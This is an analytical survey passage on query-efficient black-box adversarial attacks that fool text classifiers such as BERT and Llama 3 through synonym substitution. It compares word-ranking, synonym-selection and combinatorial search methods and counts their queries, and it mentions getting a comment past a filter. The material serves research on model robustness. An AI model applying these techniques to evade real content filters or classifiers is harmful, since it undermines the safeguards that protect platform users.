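In the example, the probability of "positive" stays at 0.85 or more after each of the 20 deletions. An attacker with label-only access therefore sees "positive" all 20 times, gives every word an importance of zero and cannot rank the words. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason deletion is useless in label-only attacks. Some of these attacks instead rank words by masking several at once or by using a surrogate model.

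If the original review scored 0.51, many single deletions would flip the label, so even an attacker who saw only labels could identify some influential words. If the classifier is very confident and its scores are rounded, the score may stay the same after every deletion, in which case it wouldn't help the attacker rank the words.

### Searching by halves

An attack that needs to change only a few words does not need to rank every word. *TextBugger* (2018) first sends each sentence to the classifier on its own, then searches for important words in the sentences that score highest for the original label. Ghosh and Rusert's BinarySelect also narrows the search to part of the text, but does so repeatedly and without relying on sentence boundaries.

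BinarySelect splits the text in two and queries the model twice, each time with one half removed. It keeps the half whose removal lowers the original label's probability more, splits that half again, and continues until one word is left. A text of n words needs about log₂ n splits, so finding one word takes about 2 log₂ n queries. That is 8 to 10 queries for a 20-word text, depending on the word's position, and about 16 for a 215-word text.

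In the review, the first split falls after "but". Removing the opening complaints about the plot and jokes raises the score, while removing the praise lowers it, so BinarySelect correctly keeps the praise. The next split separates "the two leads give warm" from "honest performances that carry it". If the effects of the deletions add up in logits, removing the first part lowers the score to 0.85 and removing the second lowers it to 0.82. BinarySelect therefore keeps the second part, where three weaker words together lower the score more than "warm" does, and after eight queries it returns "honest" instead of "warm".

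BinarySelect needs fewer queries to find further words because it reuses the scores it has already collected. It stores them in a tree and continues from the most promising segment that it has not fully explored. In this example, that segment is "the two leads give warm", and six more queries find "warm". Finding two words takes 14 queries in total, compared with 20 for scoring every word. Both methods also need one query for the original.

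Ghosh and Rusert measured how many queries it takes to find the words worth changing in 1,000 news summaries and 1,000 long film reviews, using a classifier built on ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT.

| Words found | Queries, news summaries | Queries, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 35.9 | 57.0 |
| All, by single deletions | 39.5 | 230.6 |

To find ten words, BinarySelect saves three-quarters of the queries on film reviews but less than a tenth on news summaries. If the attack has to examine every word, BinarySelect uses more queries than deleting words one at a time, because it also queries all the larger segments. A tree that ends in n single words has 2n − 1 nodes, each of which takes one query. For the 20-word review, that makes 39 queries instead of 21.

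BinarySelect often finds different words from the ones that single deletions would rank first. The top word by single deletions was missing from BinarySelect's first ten in 255 of the 1,000 news summaries and 583 of the 1,000 film reviews. It was missing from ten randomly chosen words more often, in 647 summaries and 921 reviews. These figures measure agreement between two methods, and a word that only BinarySelect picks may still be worth changing.

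To see whether it matters, Ghosh and Rusert built the same attack with each method, taking synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and allowing at most 15 changed words per text. The results depended on the texts:

| Texts and victim model | Queries, single deletions | Queries, BinarySelect | Success, single deletions | Success, BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, BERT | 222 | 150 | 53% | 47% |
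| Long film reviews, ALBERT | 318 | 172 | 47% | 32% |
| News summaries, BERT | 125 | 127 | 37% | 35% |

On Yelp reviews, BinarySelect used a third fewer queries and its success rate was six points lower, which is a reasonable trade-off. On long film reviews, it used 46% fewer queries but had about a third fewer successes. Ghosh and Rusert's headline figure of up to 60% fewer queries counts only successful attacks, for which the average on these film reviews fell from 273 queries to 106. That comparison favours BinarySelect because its average covers fewer reviews, which were probably easier to attack.

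The savings also depend on how the attack chooses synonyms. The film-review attack used about 230 of its 318 queries to score each word. TextFooler tests many more synonyms, so even ranking words without any queries would directly save only about 19% of its queries against BERT on reviews of this length.

Without the limit of 15 words, BinarySelect lost its advantage. On film reviews with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, both methods fooled the classifier nearly every time, but BinarySelect used an average of 526 queries per text, compared with 407 for single deletions. Ghosh and Rusert then simulated an attacker who knew in advance how many words had to be changed in each text and chose BinarySelect only when the number was 30 or less, which reduced the average to 341. A real attacker doesn't know this number, and when Ghosh and Rusert guessed it from the classifier's initial confidence,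 the best average was 419, slightly worse than single deletions alone.

### Switching partway through

Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, combine the two methods within a single text. They first generalise BinarySelect to split a text into N segments instead of two. When N equals the number of words, this is the same as deleting one word at a time.

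Hybrid Select keeps splitting the most promising segment until its length falls to a threshold, normally 10% of the original text, and then deletes the words in that segment one by one. In a 200-word review with N = 3, the segments shrink from 200 words to about 67, 22 and 7. Splitting stops there because 7 is below the threshold of 20. The attack uses nine queries for the splits and about seven more for single words. A sentence-level version makes its first cut at sentence boundaries, which keeps the remaining text more natural.

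Dynamic Select chooses N based on the length of the text. Belde and colleagues divided texts from a validation set into five length ranges and recorded which N needed the fewest queries in each. For film reviews, the best N was 3 for texts of up to 600 words, 2 for 600 to 800 words, and 6 for longer texts. An attacker would have to run many trial attacks to find these values. The average number of queries per attack doesn't include the queries used in those trials.

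Belde and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets and six victim models: DistilBERT, DeBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, T5 and Llama 3 (Llama 3 on only two of the datasets). They put no limit on the number of changed words and counted queries only for successful attacks. Their main claim is an average reduction in queries of up to 25.82% with no loss of effectiveness. Their example is an attack on DistilBERT with film reviews, where BinarySelect took 484 queries and sentence-level Hybrid Select took 362. The standard method of deleting words one by one took 425, so Hybrid Select used 15% fewer queries than that.

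The other results vary widely. On film reviews with GPT-2, a sentence-level version cut the average number of queries from 593 to 428, or 28%, and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%. On Yelp reviews with the same model, every new method needed more queries than single deletions. Combining Hybrid with Dynamic Select lowered success on film reviews from 90% to 69% for GPT-2 and from 98% to 73% for GPT-Neo. Word-level Hybrid Select with N = 3 is the safer choice. With DistilBERT, it used about 10% fewer queries on news summaries and 8% fewer on film reviews, and success fell by only one point in each case.

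### One query for a group of similar texts

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi test real synonyms, as PWWS does, but try to avoid a separate query for each one. Their attack gives every word two scores and multiplies them.

One score of a word's importance comes from a model that the attacker trains on different data, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on a film-review classifier. The model uses attention, which weights each word by how much it contributes to the model's own prediction. A single pass through this model weights every word in the text without querying the victim model. Other attacks learn the entire ranking away from the victim model, so the number of queries needed to rank the words no longer grows with the length of the text.

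The other score estimates how far the victim model's confidence could fall if the attacker replaced the word. It takes four steps:

1. The attacker substitutes each permitted synonym in turn, which gives up to ten trial texts per word in the review.
2. A sentence encoder, a program that represents meaning numerically, turns each trial text into a vector.
3. Locality-sensitive hashing gives each vector a short code, such that vectors pointing in similar directions usually get the same one. The attacker draws five random vectors and records, for each, whether its dot product with the trial text's vector is negative. This produces a code of five bits, and trial texts with equal codes go into the same group.
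4. The attacker sends one random text from each group to the victim model and keeps the largest fall in confidence.

If the ten trial texts for every word in the review formed two groups, this would take 40 queries instead of 200. It needs at least one query for each word that has a permitted synonym, so the number of queries still grows with the length of the text. The ranking itself may well take more queries than deletion.

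Two vectors separated by an angle θ have a (1 − θ/π)⁵ chance of getting the same five-bit code. At 18 degrees this is 0.59, so a typical round of hashing has a 41% chance of separating them. The attack runs 15 rounds, each with new random vectors, and uses only the round with the fewest groups, which presumably lowers the chance of separation somewhat. Maheshwary and colleagues give the chance of separating two similar texts as (1 − (1 − θ/π)⁵)¹⁵, or about one in 700,000 for this angle, but that is the chance that the texts are separated in all 15 rounds. Separating them is a minor problem because it adds only an extra query.

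Grouping unlike texts does more harm. The method assumes that texts with similar meanings affect the victim model almost equally, but adversarial examples exist because this is sometimes false. If all ten trial texts for "warm" were put in one group, the attacker would have a one-in-ten chance of testing "cordial". If it tested any of the other nine, "warm" would get a score of zero and drop down the ranking.

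In practice the grouping works reasonably well. With the same synonyms and constraints as each rival attack, and BERT as the victim model, the average number of queries fell as follows:

| Rival attack and texts | Queries, rival | Queries, attention and hashing | Success, rival | Success, attention and hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, long film reviews | 1,584 | 563 | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| TextFooler, long film reviews | 1,130 | 750 | 98.8% | 98.4% |
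| TextFooler, Yelp reviews | 810 | 546 | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| TextFooler, sentence pairs | 113 | 100 | 85.9% | 86.2% |

The paper's average query reduction of 75% also includes comparisons with two search methods that use far more queries, one of them over 81,000 per film review. Its claim of at least 33% fewer queries than TextFooler holds for the film reviews in this table but not for the sentence pairs, where the reduction was 12%. Since the new ranking doesn't use many fewer queries than deletion, much of the reduction relative to TextFooler probably comes from a better order, which leaves fewer synonyms to test before the label flips. The attack's advantage was largest when the number of queries was capped. With a limit of 1,000 queries per text and PWWS's synonyms, it fooled the film-review classifiers on at least 200 more of 500 texts than the best rival.

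Maheshwary and colleagues also tested their attack with each component removed. On film reviews, the full attack made 563 queries, compared with 695 without attention and 851 without hashing. The last figure is odd, because ranking words by attention alone should need no queries to the victim model. Perhaps that version still tested every synonym separately.

### Words that matter only together

All these methods assume that the effect of removing a word or segment shows how useful changing it will be to the attacker. This assumption fails when words are redundant. Suppose either "warm" or "honest" is enough to keep the review at 0.95, but deleting both lowers it to 0.40. Deleting each word alone then gives both an importance of zero and ranks them below "carry". *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), a paper on explaining neural networks, calls this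 the saturation problem.

Removing larger segments helps only while the two words are in the same segment. If BinarySelect removed the second half of the review, which contains both "warm" and "honest", the classifier's score would fall sharply. The next split separates them, so removing either part leaves one of the words in place, and the score no longer indicates where the important words are.

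Testing pairs of words would reveal the effect, but the review has 190 pairs and a 215-word text has 23,005. Larger combinations are more numerous still. *CIDR* (2023), a method for explaining text classifiers, scores pairs of words to detect these interactions. It cites a proof that finding a minimum set of features to remove is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Building combinations up step by step requires fewer tests, but as *Random Intersection Trees* (2013) points out, it finds a large combination only if some of the smaller ones inside it already have a detectable effect. *PivotAttack* builds combinations this way, using only the model's labels, to find a set of words that together keep the label unchanged.

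Even a ranking that is accurate at the start can go out of date. TextFooler ranks the words once, using the original text. After it replaces "warm", "honest" may be the only word keeping the label from changing, but its recorded importance is still zero. Ranking the words again would correct this, but it would take about 20 more queries after every replacement.

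## Why choosing a synonym takes queries

After choosing to change "warm", the attacker needs a list of possible replacements and a way to pick one. Making the list takes no queries, but picking from it normally takes one query per candidate, because a dictionary doesn't show how each synonym affects the classifier's output. In this example, "cordial" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.25, while the other nine synonyms leave it unchanged.

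### Where the candidates come from

WordNet is a database that groups English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into sets of synonyms, with one set for each meaning. Miller (1995) reports that it contained more than 118,000 word forms, and that about 40% of words had at least one synonym. A word with several meanings belongs to several sets. The noun "leaf", for example, is in one set with "foliage", another with "folio", and a third for the hinged part of a table. WordNet does not identify which meaning a sentence uses. An attacker who looks up "leads" for the review will therefore find "stars", but also "tethers", because a lead can be a leash.

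HowNet, a Chinese and English database, describes each meaning of a word with sememes, basic units of meaning from a fixed list. Attackers treat words with the same sememes as interchangeable. This can produce more candidates than WordNet, but some are only loosely related to the original word, because two words can share their sememes without being synonyms.

TextFooler uses word embeddings that have been corrected to move antonyms apart and known synonyms closer together. To find synonyms for "warm", an attacker measures the cosine similarity between its vector and that of every other word in the vocabulary, then takes the closest words. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

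If the attacker blanks out "warm" in "the two leads give warm, honest performances", a masked language model such as BERT may return "solid", which the attacker could use, or "wooden", which fits the grammar but turns praise into criticism. The model ranks words by how likely they are in that position, and opposites are often equally likely.

*Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared these sources in attacks on BERT, using the same search method and limits of 10 to 80 candidates per word. Attacks with WordNet and HowNet needed the fewest queries, but attacks with the corrected embeddings or masked language models succeeded significantly more often. On news summaries, raising the limit from 10 to 50 increased the number of queries by 121% and the success rate by 19%, and reduced the number of words changed by 15%. The limit made little difference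 for WordNet and HowNet, probably because they list few replacements for most words.

Yoo and colleagues got a different order of sources when they attacked BERT on Yelp reviews and ranked words by deletion. HowNet succeeded 92% of the time with 364 queries, WordNet 54% with 238, and the corrected embeddings 34% with 189. Filters probably explain much of the difference. Zhan and colleagues compared the sources before adding filters, while Yoo and colleagues filtered all the candidates and applied an extra word-similarity test to those from the embeddings.

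### Filtering the list

A part-of-speech filter rejects "heat" as a replacement for the adjective "warm", but it allows "tethers" as a replacement for "leads" because both are plural nouns. To catch a bad swap like the second one, the attacker needs to check the whole sentence. The attacker compares a sentence encoder's vectors for the texts before and after the swap, and rejects the swap if the angle between them is too large.

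Jin and colleagues give examples of TextFooler's substitutions with and without this check. In a review that describes a film as "like a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "mise" when it ran without the check. With the check it chose "spot", which is better English but still loses the reference to the television series *Melrose Place*. In another review, it changed "very expressive" faces to "very diction" without the check and "very affective" with it.

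The filters in an attack's software can differ from those in its paper. Jin and colleagues require a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the original word and its replacement. TextAttack, the software library of Morris and colleagues, sets the minimum at 0.5 because its developers found that value in the original code. A lower minimum lets in more candidates, which increases the number of queries per word.

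The original code also left out a division by π when it converted angles into similarity scores. Its threshold of 0.5 therefore allowed angles of only up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), while the correct formula would have allowed up to 90 degrees. TextAttack reproduces the stricter limit.

TextAttack's version of this check compares each new text with the current text, which may already contain replacements, instead of with the original. Small shifts in meaning can therefore add up. In the worst case, three swaps that each turn the vector by 29 degrees would turn it by 86 degrees in total. The check also skips texts shorter than 15 words. If the original code treated short texts similarly, that would explain why removing the check hardly affected attacks on sentence pairs, which averaged 57 queries without it and 60 with it.

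Other attacks filter much less. This table shows how TextAttack implements four of them:

| Attack | Source of candidates | Checks on meaning and grammar |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Corrected embeddings, up to 50 per word | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | Sentence similarity |
| PWWS | WordNet | None |
| Particle swarm attack | HowNet | None |

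Without filters, some successes are doubtful. In one example from the PWWS paper, a viewer writes that a film "was funny as hell". Replacing "funny" with its WordNet synonym "laughable" changes the classifier's prediction from 97% positive to 75% negative. "Laughable" is usually an insult, so the new label is at least partly defensible.

Filters save queries only if the attacker applies them before querying the victim model. TextAttack does this, and its search methods receive only candidates that have passed the filters.

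### How TextFooler chooses

TextFooler takes the words in order of importance. For each word, it inserts every remaining candidate c into the current text and sends the result, X_c, to the victim model. With X for the original text and Y for its label, the rule is:

- If any candidate changes the label, choose the one among these with the highest sentence similarity, Sim(X, X_c), and stop.
- If none does, choose the candidate with the lowest probability of the original label, F_Y(X_c). Keep the swap only if this is lower than the probability for the current text, then go on to the next word.

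In the review, ranking by deletion put "warm" first, followed by "honest", "performances" and "carry". TextFooler sends ten versions of the review with "warm" replaced and keeps "cordial", which lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.70. With "cordial" in place, it tests ten synonyms for "honest", and "frank" lowers the probability to 0.59. None of the ten synonyms for "performances" lowers it further, so that word stays. Among the synonyms for "carry", "bear" lowers the probability to 0.46 and flips the label.

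This takes 30 queries for the three words that TextFooler changes, if the filters remove no candidates, and another 10 for "performances".

TextFooler tests every synonym for "carry", even if the first one flips the label, to find the flipping candidate that best preserves the meaning. Belde and colleagues instead test WordNet's synonyms from most to least similar and stop at the first flip. If "bear" is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, this takes 5.5 queries on average instead of 10. The earlier words need as many queries as before, because none of their synonyms flips the label and the attack has to test them all to find the largest drop.

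### How PWWS chooses

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced PWWS, which chooses a synonym for every word before it changes any of them. Write P(y|x) for the probability of the original label y given the original text x, and L_i for the candidate set of the i-th word. PWWS chooses the candidate

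w_i* = argmax over w′ in L_i of [P(y|x) − P(y|x with w′ in place of w_i)].

If x_i* is the text with only this replacement, the gain from it is

ΔP_i* = P(y|x) − P(y|x_i*).

PWWS also measures each word's saliency, which is the effect of masking it. With x̂_i for the text masked in this way,

S_i = P(y|x) − P(y|x̂_i).

The score that decides the order of replacement is the gain multiplied by a softmax of the saliencies:

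H_i = ΔP_i* · exp(S_i) / (exp(S₁) + … + exp(S_n)).

PWWS then makes the chosen replacements from the highest H to the lowest and stops when the label changes.

In the review, "cordial" has a gain of 0.25, "frank" and "bear" have gains of 0.03, and the best candidates for the other 17 words have gains of 0. If masking a word has the same effect as deleting it, PWWS replaces "warm", "honest" and "carry" in that order. It does not replace "performances", because it has already tested the synonyms and none of them helps.

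The order depends mainly on the gains, and the saliencies affect it much less than the name of the attack suggests. "Warm" has the highest saliency in the review and gets a softmax weight of 0.055, while "thin" has one of the lowest and gets 0.049. Even if masking a word cuts the probability by 0.5, that word gets only 1.65 times the weight of a word whose masking has no effect.

An experiment by Ren and colleagues fits this explanation. They attacked a convolutional network on long film reviews, replacing words in three different orders but choosing synonyms by the same rule each time. Replacing words in the order they appeared reduced the network's accuracy to 10.0%, ordering them by saliency reduced it to 9.6%, and PWWS reduced it to 5.5%. PWWS also replaced fewer words, 3.8% compared with about 15% for the others. None of these attacks ordered words by gain alone, so it is unclear exactly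 how much saliency contributed.

PWWS measures the gain from each synonym in the original text, so its choices can be out of date once it has replaced a few words. TextFooler avoids this problem by testing each synonym alongside the replacements it has already made.

Ren and colleagues also let PWWS replace names. If a review mentions a place, the attack can substitute the place name that occurs most often in texts with other labels. Finding that name takes no queries but requires a collection of labelled texts, which is why TextAttack leaves this feature out of its version. Changing a name can also change the facts in a text, so it is not synonym substitution in the ordinary sense.

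### Counting the queries

The two attacks reach the same altered review at very different cost:

| Queries for | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 1 | 1 |
| Deleting or masking each word | 20 | 20 |
| Synonyms of "warm", "honest" and "carry" | 30 | 30 |
| Synonyms of other words | 10 | 170 |
| Further combinations of swaps | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 61 | 223 |

PWWS makes 200 synonym queries before it tries any combination. TextFooler tests combinations along the way, because it puts each new synonym into a text that already contains the earlier replacements. Skipping the nine stop words would reduce PWWS's 200 queries to 110, still nearly three times TextFooler's 40. With the same candidate sets, TextFooler can never make more synonym queries than PWWS, since it tests each word's synonyms at most once and stops when the label flips. The two are equal only when TextFooler has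 to try every word. In tests on BERT by Yoo and colleagues, PWWS also used more queries than ranking by deletion, on both Yelp reviews and short film reviews.

The source of an attack's synonyms reveals little about the access it needs. Papers describe both PWWS and TextFooler as synonym substitution, but both need score access to choose synonyms. If a service returned only labels, PWWS could not compute gains or saliencies for this review, and TextFooler could use only the part of its rule that deals with candidates that flip the label.

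### Learning from earlier attacks

An attacker who has already attacked many positive reviews containing "warm" may know which replacements tend to work. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this history to discard weak candidates without querying the victim model. It ranks words as TextFooler does and saves queries only when choosing synonyms.

The attack keeps a table of every replacement it has tested, with the original word, the label of the text and the resulting fall in confidence. The first time it meets "warm" in a positive text, it tests all the synonyms. After that, it proceeds as follows:

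1. It sorts the synonyms in the table by their average fall in confidence.
2. It picks a pivot, a synonym that serves as the standard for the others. By default this is the one 30% of the way down the list, which for ten synonyms is the third best.
3. It compares every synonym with the pivot in a statistical test and keeps only those whose effect is significantly larger.
4. It sends only texts with these synonyms to the victim model and adds the results to the table.

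The test is Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two sets of measurements vary equally. For a candidate c and the pivot p, with average falls m_c and m_p, variances s_c² and s_p², and n_c and n_p earlier measurements,

t = (m_c − m_p) / √(s_c²/n_c + s_p²/n_p).

The attack keeps c if t is above a threshold. Suppose the attacker has tested "cordial" and the pivot in four earlier reviews each. The average fall is 0.20 for "cordial", with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.05 for the pivot, with a standard deviation of 0.06. This gives t = 2.6. With the default significance level of 0.3, the threshold is about 0.56, so the attack keeps "cordial". A synonym with an average fall of 0.07 and the same standard deviation as "cordial" has t = 0.34, so the attack drops it.

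The default level is lenient, as scientists more often use 0.05, but a candidate can pass only if its average is higher than the pivot's. At most two of the ten synonyms remain. If the attacker had a useful history for all four words that TextFooler tests in the review, they would make at most 8 synonym queries instead of 40, and the total would fall from 61 to at most 29.

Lv and colleagues compared the attack with TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets, using three victim models:

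| Texts | TextFooler, BERT | BufferSearch, BERT | Reduction, BERT | Reduction, convolutional and recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 145 | 86 | 40% | 46% and 47% |
| Yelp reviews | 502 | 347 | 31% | 30% and 27% |
| Long film reviews | 694 | 502 | 28% | 22% and 23% |

The average reduction over the nine comparisons was 32.6%. The attack remained almost as effective. BERT's accuracy under attack was 10.5% instead of 9.5% on short film reviews, 1.9% instead of 0.6% on Yelp reviews, and 11.7% instead of 11.2% on long film reviews. However, BufferSearch changed slightly more words.

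BufferSearch saves less on long texts mainly because ranking uses a larger share of the queries there, and BufferSearch doesn't reduce ranking queries. Subtracting one query for the original text and one per word, using each dataset's average length, gives an estimate of the queries used to choose synonyms. These fell by roughly 40% to 60% in all nine comparisons.

BufferSearch needs scores, because its table consists of changes in confidence. It also needs a history of many texts that share words and labels, all sent to the same victim model. Someone who wants to get a single comment past a filter has no such history, and an update to the model could make an existing one misleading. Most importantly, BufferSearch assumes that a synonym that worked in one text will tend to work in another. The small loss of effectiveness suggests that this is often true for reviews, which reuse the same vocabulary.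 It may be less true for texts on more varied subjects.

When Lv and colleagues filled the table beforehand by attacking between 1,000 and 10,000 other reviews, performance improved slightly at most. Those earlier attacks also need queries, which an average for the 1,000 test reviews does not include.

The published algorithm leaves some cases unspecified. A synonym with only one earlier measurement has no variance, so the attacker can't calculate t. If a word has three synonyms or fewer, the pivot is the best of them, so none can beat it and the algorithm, followed literally, would discard them all. A synonym that performs badly in its first few tests may never be tested again, because the attack collects new measurements only for candidates it still sends.

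### Choosing with labels alone

With label-only access, the attacker has no reason to prefer one candidate over another unless it flips the label. After ten queries about "warm" that all return "positive", the attacker might choose the synonym closest in meaning, or a random one. Closeness in meaning is easy to measure without the victim model, but it is a poor predictor of what will fool a classifier. If "cordial", "frank" and "bear" are not the closest synonyms for the words they replace, an attacker who always takes the closest synonym will never find the combination that works.

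Ren and colleagues' experiments give an idea of what the attacker loses. One of their simple attacks replaces words with random WordNet synonyms until the label changes, which requires only labels. Another goes through the text in order and uses scores to find the best synonym for each word. The victim models' accuracy was:

| Texts and victim model | Before the attack | Random synonyms | Best synonyms by score |
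|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews, convolutional network | 86.6% | 45.4% | 10.0% |
| Long film reviews, recurrent network | 84.9% | 37.8% | 3.6% |
| News articles, convolutional network | 90.6% | 74.1% | 60.7% |
| Questions by topic, recurrent network | 92.0% | 74.5% | 62.5% |

Random synonyms fooled the models on about half of the film reviews that they had classified correctly, so an attacker can find some adversarial texts without scores. Choosing synonyms by score fooled the models on about nine in ten or more. It also replaced fewer words, for example 4.3% instead of 17.8% with the recurrent network on film reviews. But choosing by score takes one query per candidate, while the random attack needs only one per replacement.

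Labels become more useful when a text is close to the point where the classifier's label changes. Once the review contains "cordial" and "frank", ten labels are enough to identify "bear" as the right replacement for "carry". Labels are similarly useful from the start when an attack begins with a heavily altered text that already has the wrong label. The attacker can then bring the text closer to its original meaning by trying a milder synonym for one word at a time and keeping it if the label stays wrong.

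Even then, testing whole candidate sets takes many queries, so label-only attacks try to avoid it. Guo and colleagues describe HQA-Attack as using a single synonym to represent a direction of change instead of querying the entire set. Their own attack, LBA, picks synonyms at random. It measures similarity, grammar and fluency locally and discards many of the less promising versions without a query. It also counts how often changes at each position have led to a wrong label, and favours positions with higher counts. These counts don't help it choose between synonyms at the same position.

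### Choosing with no queries

An attacker who can't query the victim classifier can still choose the closest synonym in a thesaurus or the word a language model rates most likely, but neither method uses any information about the classifier. The most likely word may be a bad choice, because it is probably common in similar texts and the classifier may have learned to handle it well.

A surrogate model offers better guidance. In an example from *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), the attacker replaces "hate" with "abhor" because it raises the surrogate's probability of the target label more than the other available synonyms do. This is ordinary score-based selection on the attacker's own model, so it helps only if the victim model reacts similarly.

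Without queries, the attacker also can't check that the altered text works before using it. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reduces this risk by using several surrogates to prepare a set of altered texts, and counts the attack as successful if any of them fools the victim model. This can help an attacker who can submit ten versions of a comment, but an attacker limited to one submission has to choose among them without feedback.

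## Searching over combinations of changes with scores

TextFooler and PWWS go through a text word by word and never return to a word they have replaced, so they leave nearly all combinations of replacements untried. In a text of W words with T candidates each, an attacker can keep every word or replace it in T ways. As Yoo and colleagues calculate, this allows

(T + 1)^W − 1

altered texts. For the twenty-word review with ten candidates per word, that is 11²⁰ − 1, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. Testing them all at a thousand queries per second would take about 21 billion years. When TextFooler chooses synonyms, it tests at most 200 of them, one for each candidate. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, criticise ranked attacks for this restriction.

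Replacing every word at random fools the classifier about once in 1,000 tries, so the hard part is finding a text that fools it with few changes.

### Greedy and beam search

In ranked search, the number of queries grows in proportion to W × T. Full greedy search skips the ranking. In each round, it tests every candidate for every unchanged word, keeps the swap that lowers the original label's probability most, and starts the next round from the new text.

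On the review, full greedy search uses 200 queries in the first round and picks "cordial". In the second round, 19 words are left, so it uses 190 queries and picks "frank". In the third, it uses 180 and picks "bear", which flips the label. The total is 570 queries, not counting the original text, while TextFooler needed 61 for the same result. The gap is larger for longer texts. A 200-word text that needs ten replacements takes 19,550 queries with full greedy search and at most 2,201 with ranked search. Longer texts have more words to test in each round and usually need more rounds, so the number of queries for full greedy search grows roughly with W² × T.

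Beam search keeps the best b texts after each round instead of one:

```
beam = {original text}
repeat:
    new = all texts made by replacing one more word of a text in beam
    if new is empty: stop, the attack has failed
    query every text in new
    if the best text in new changes the label: return it
    beam = the b texts in new with the lowest
           probability of the original label
```

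With b = 1, this is full greedy search. With b = 4, attacking the review takes 200 queries in the first round, up to 760 in the second and up to 720 in the third, for a total of up to 1,680. The attacker can save a few queries by not resending texts that can be reached in two ways.

The extra queries help only when replacements interact. Suppose "gentle" lowers the score less than "cordial" when each is used alone, but much more when each is combined with "frank". Greedy search keeps only "cordial", while a beam of four can keep both versions. If every replacement lowers the logit lead by a fixed amount, as in the original example, greedy search finds the smallest set of changes, and a wider beam can't improve on it.

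### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm combines altered texts with each other. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to text as follows:

1. The attacker makes 60 copies of the original and changes one random word in each. To choose the replacement, they query the word's candidates and keep the one that gives the target label the highest probability.
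2. If any text now gets the target label, the attack stops.
3. Otherwise, the best text passes unchanged into the next generation.
4. To fill the other 59 places, the attacker draws pairs of parents, favouring texts with a high probability of the target label. Each child takes every word at random from one parent or the other.
5. The attacker changes one more random word in each child, as in step 1, and returns to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

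In the review, a text with "cordial" has a 0.30 probability of being "negative" and one with "frank" has a 0.08 probability, so the first is almost four times as likely to become a parent. A child of the two has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both replacements and the same chance of inheriting neither.

With ten candidates per word, the first generation takes up to 600 queries and each later one up to 590, for a total of about 12,000. An attacker who stores replies can avoid many of these queries, since only 200 different texts are possible in the first generation. The limit depends on the number of generations, the population size and T, but not on the length of the text, although a longer text may need more generations.

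Alzantot and colleagues attacked a recurrent network using film reviews of up to 100 words. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 97% of them and changed 14.7% of the words. Repeatedly making the same kind of random change to a single text succeeded on only 52% and changed 19%. Keeping a population therefore clearly helped, but the experiment did not compare the genetic algorithm with a ranked or full greedy search. Twenty volunteers gave the altered reviews their original label 92.3% of the time.

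### Particle swarms

Particle swarm optimisation also keeps many texts, but makes each one more like the best texts found so far. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) start with 60 copies of the original, called particles, and replace one random word in each. They record the best version of each particle and the best text in the whole swarm, judged by the probability of the target label.

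Every word in a particle also has a velocity, v, which controls how likely it is to change. In each iteration the attack updates it to

ωv + (1 − ω)[I(p, x) + I(g, x)],

where x is the current word, p is the word in the same place in the particle's own best text, and g is the word there in the swarm's best text. I is 1 if the two words match and −1 if they differ. The weight ω falls from 0.8 towards 0.2 over 20 iterations. A particle may then move towards its own best text and afterwards towards the swarm's best, copying each word with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Moves towards its own best are more common early on, and moves towards the swarm's best are more common later. Finally, the particle may receive a random replacement, which becomes less likely as it moves away from the original and impossible once half its words have changed.

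The printed formula probably has a reversed sign. If a word keeps differing from both best texts, its velocity approaches −2, and the particle copies the better word only 12% of the time. With the signs reversed, it would copy the better word 88% of the time, which fits the method's purpose.

The random replacements can take a great many queries. In the version that Yoo and colleagues tested, the attack scores every possible one-word change to a particle and then draws one. For the review, this takes up to 200 queries per particle and 12,000 per iteration. The total grows with the number of iterations, the number of particles, W and T.

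Zang and colleagues compared search methods on the same candidate sets. Against BERT, with WordNet synonyms as candidates, the swarm succeeded on 96.2% of long film reviews, the genetic algorithm on 92.9% and PWWS's search on 73.0%. On sentence pairs, their success rates were 62.6%, 56.0% and 52.7%. The results for other candidate sources are less reliable because two rows of the table, for different searches with different candidates, contain the same six numbers, so at least one row is almost certainly a copying error.

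### A benchmark with the candidates held constant

Many early papers changed the search method and the candidates or filters at the same time, so a higher success rate could have come from either change. In 2020 Yoo and colleagues compared the search methods under the same conditions. They attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, short film reviews and sentence pairs. They also attacked an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on the Yelp and film reviews.

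The three search spaces took their candidate replacements from corrected embeddings, HowNet and WordNet, respectively. Every replacement had to keep the part of speech, and the altered text had to score at least 0.9 on a measure of sentence similarity. The embedding space also required a similarity of 0.9 between the original word and its replacement. No attack could change a word twice, but each could send as many queries as its search required.

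These are the results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with the success rate followed by the average number of queries in successful attacks:

| Search method | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9%, 61 | 72.3%, 279 | 53.9%, 118 |
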